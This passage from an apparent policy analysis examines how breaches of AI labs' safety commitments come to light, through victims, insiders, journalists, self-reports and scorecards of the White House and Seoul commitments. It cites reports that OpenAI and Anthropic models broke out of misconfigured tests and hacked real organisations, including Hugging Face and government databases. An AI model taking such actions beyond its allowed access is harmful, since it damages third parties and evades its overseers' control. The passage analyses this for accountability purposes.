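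OpenAI disputes this account. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said California was singling OpenAI out for a problem every major lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with the attorney general. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state's claims are still allegations, and they rely on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than on any agreement between labs.

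After the attack, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have reached "critical", the highest cybersecurity risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Calvin said that at this level OpenAI must put certain safeguards in place before continuing development. Because OpenAI had not released the model, Calvin and Johnston would have had little reason to raise the issue if Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack.

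On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when every lab could expect questions about its own tests. The theory of self-reporting predicts that companies will confess more readily as the risk of discovery rises, but Anthropic may simply have searched its records and published what it found.

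ITPro describes a wave of further admissions after the Hugging Face revelations, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California says both OpenAI and third parties identified more attacks, some on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. Once one victim had spoken, companies and outsiders knew what to look for. A pact office could expect a similar rise in reports after a first proven breach, and that rise wouldn't necessarily mean that cheating had increased.

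### Scoring the White House and Seoul promises

Scorecards cover every company that signed a commitment, so they depend less on which cases became news. In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary promises from 15 AI companies on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 on what they had made public by the end of 2024.

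The study divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores. Two researchers independently assigned each score and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. A company got a point only if its own public documents, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The 16 companies averaged 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, then Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%, while Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Some points were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made neither got full marks.

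Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero, three got two of the three available points, and two got one. That adds up to 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%, which matches the average in the paper's abstract but not the 22.9% given in its results.

Wang and colleagues' scores are best read as a measure of how much companies disclose. A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. A company could also score high without complying, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other conduct contradicted those steps, and a convincing false statement would have earned the same point as a true one.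 They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggest a public report six months after signing.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because signatories had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Ahead of the summit, OpenAI (2025) published its own account of how it was meeting its promises and cited the framework it had first issued in December 2023, five months before Seoul. This shows that OpenAI met the requirement, but not that the commitment changed what it did.

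The Midas Project (2025) reviewed 16 signatories that month and found that most, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. The number of signatories later reached 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, still hadn't published a framework by November 2025.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the other 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use in the industry would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. These scores measure the quality of the plans, not whether companies followed them. Stelling and colleagues found much of the language so vague that outsiders would struggle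 to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

The Seoul text also contains a promise much closer to the terms of a pact. Signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Checking whether a company has kept that promise requires knowing what it found in its own tests and what it did next, which can't be learned by counting published frameworks.

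### Which breaches each channel could reveal

| Channel | Breaches it could reveal | Breaches it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Attacks and other damage outside the lab | Forbidden training or internal use that hasn't yet hurt anyone |
| Insiders | Almost any breach they know about and understand | Work divided among people who each see a small part, or done by AI agents |
| Journalists | Missing documents, evasive answers and anything a source leaks | Breaches with no source and no public trace |
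| The lab itself | Anything it has discovered | What it hasn't noticed or prefers to hide |
| Outside readers | Missing reports and contradictions between documents | False statements that agree with each other |

In the running example, a lab hides 4 × 10²⁶ operations of reinforcement learning. The run damages nobody's computers, so no victim would report it, and the lab's published documents would leave it out. A journalist would need a source, probably an insider or a supplier's employee. Only the lab and people with direct knowledge could expose the breach without help.

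Yet no insider revealed a hidden breach in any of the five cases in the table. Korbak criticised public terms. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement helped expose secret contract terms, but those terms didn't break a safety commitment. The labs may have had few hidden breaches, or the people who knew about them may have kept quiet, and the cases fit both explanations equally well.

The channels also depend on one another. Fortune's questions gave PauseAI much of its case against Google, and PauseAI's campaign then gave journalists a new story. Hugging Face's disclosure led to OpenAI's, which provided material for watchdogs and a state with subpoena powers. Most rows of the first table credit an exposure to a single channel, which makes the channels look more separate than they are.

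### Why the cases don't give a success rate

Nobody knows how many breaches of AI commitments have occurred, so the share that has been exposed is also unknown. Five exposed breaches would be 100% of the total if there were no others, but only 10% if there were 45 more. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control doesn't provide that total, because it comes from one company and can include only the incidents that company knew about, and a loss of control doesn't necessarily break a commitment.

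Researchers sometimes estimate a hidden total from the overlap between two lists. Suppose journalists find 10 breaches and watchdogs find 8, with 4 on both lists. The watchdogs have found 40% of the journalists' cases. If they find the same share of all breaches, the total is 8 / 0.4 = 20, and 6 remain unknown. But this works only if the two groups search independently. If the watchdogs got most of their leads from the newspapers, all 8 of their cases might be on the journalists' list, and the estimate would fall to 10 even if the true total was 20. The estimate would also miss breaches that neither group could see, such as the hidden training run.

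The short delays in these cases are misleading for a similar reason. Most of the problems came out within days or weeks, but problems that take years to surface can't be on the list yet. In Beri and Baker's whistleblower cases, ongoing wrongdoing whose end date was known lasted a median of about three years. If a lab broke a promise in early 2026 and hid it for that long, the public would learn of it in 2029.
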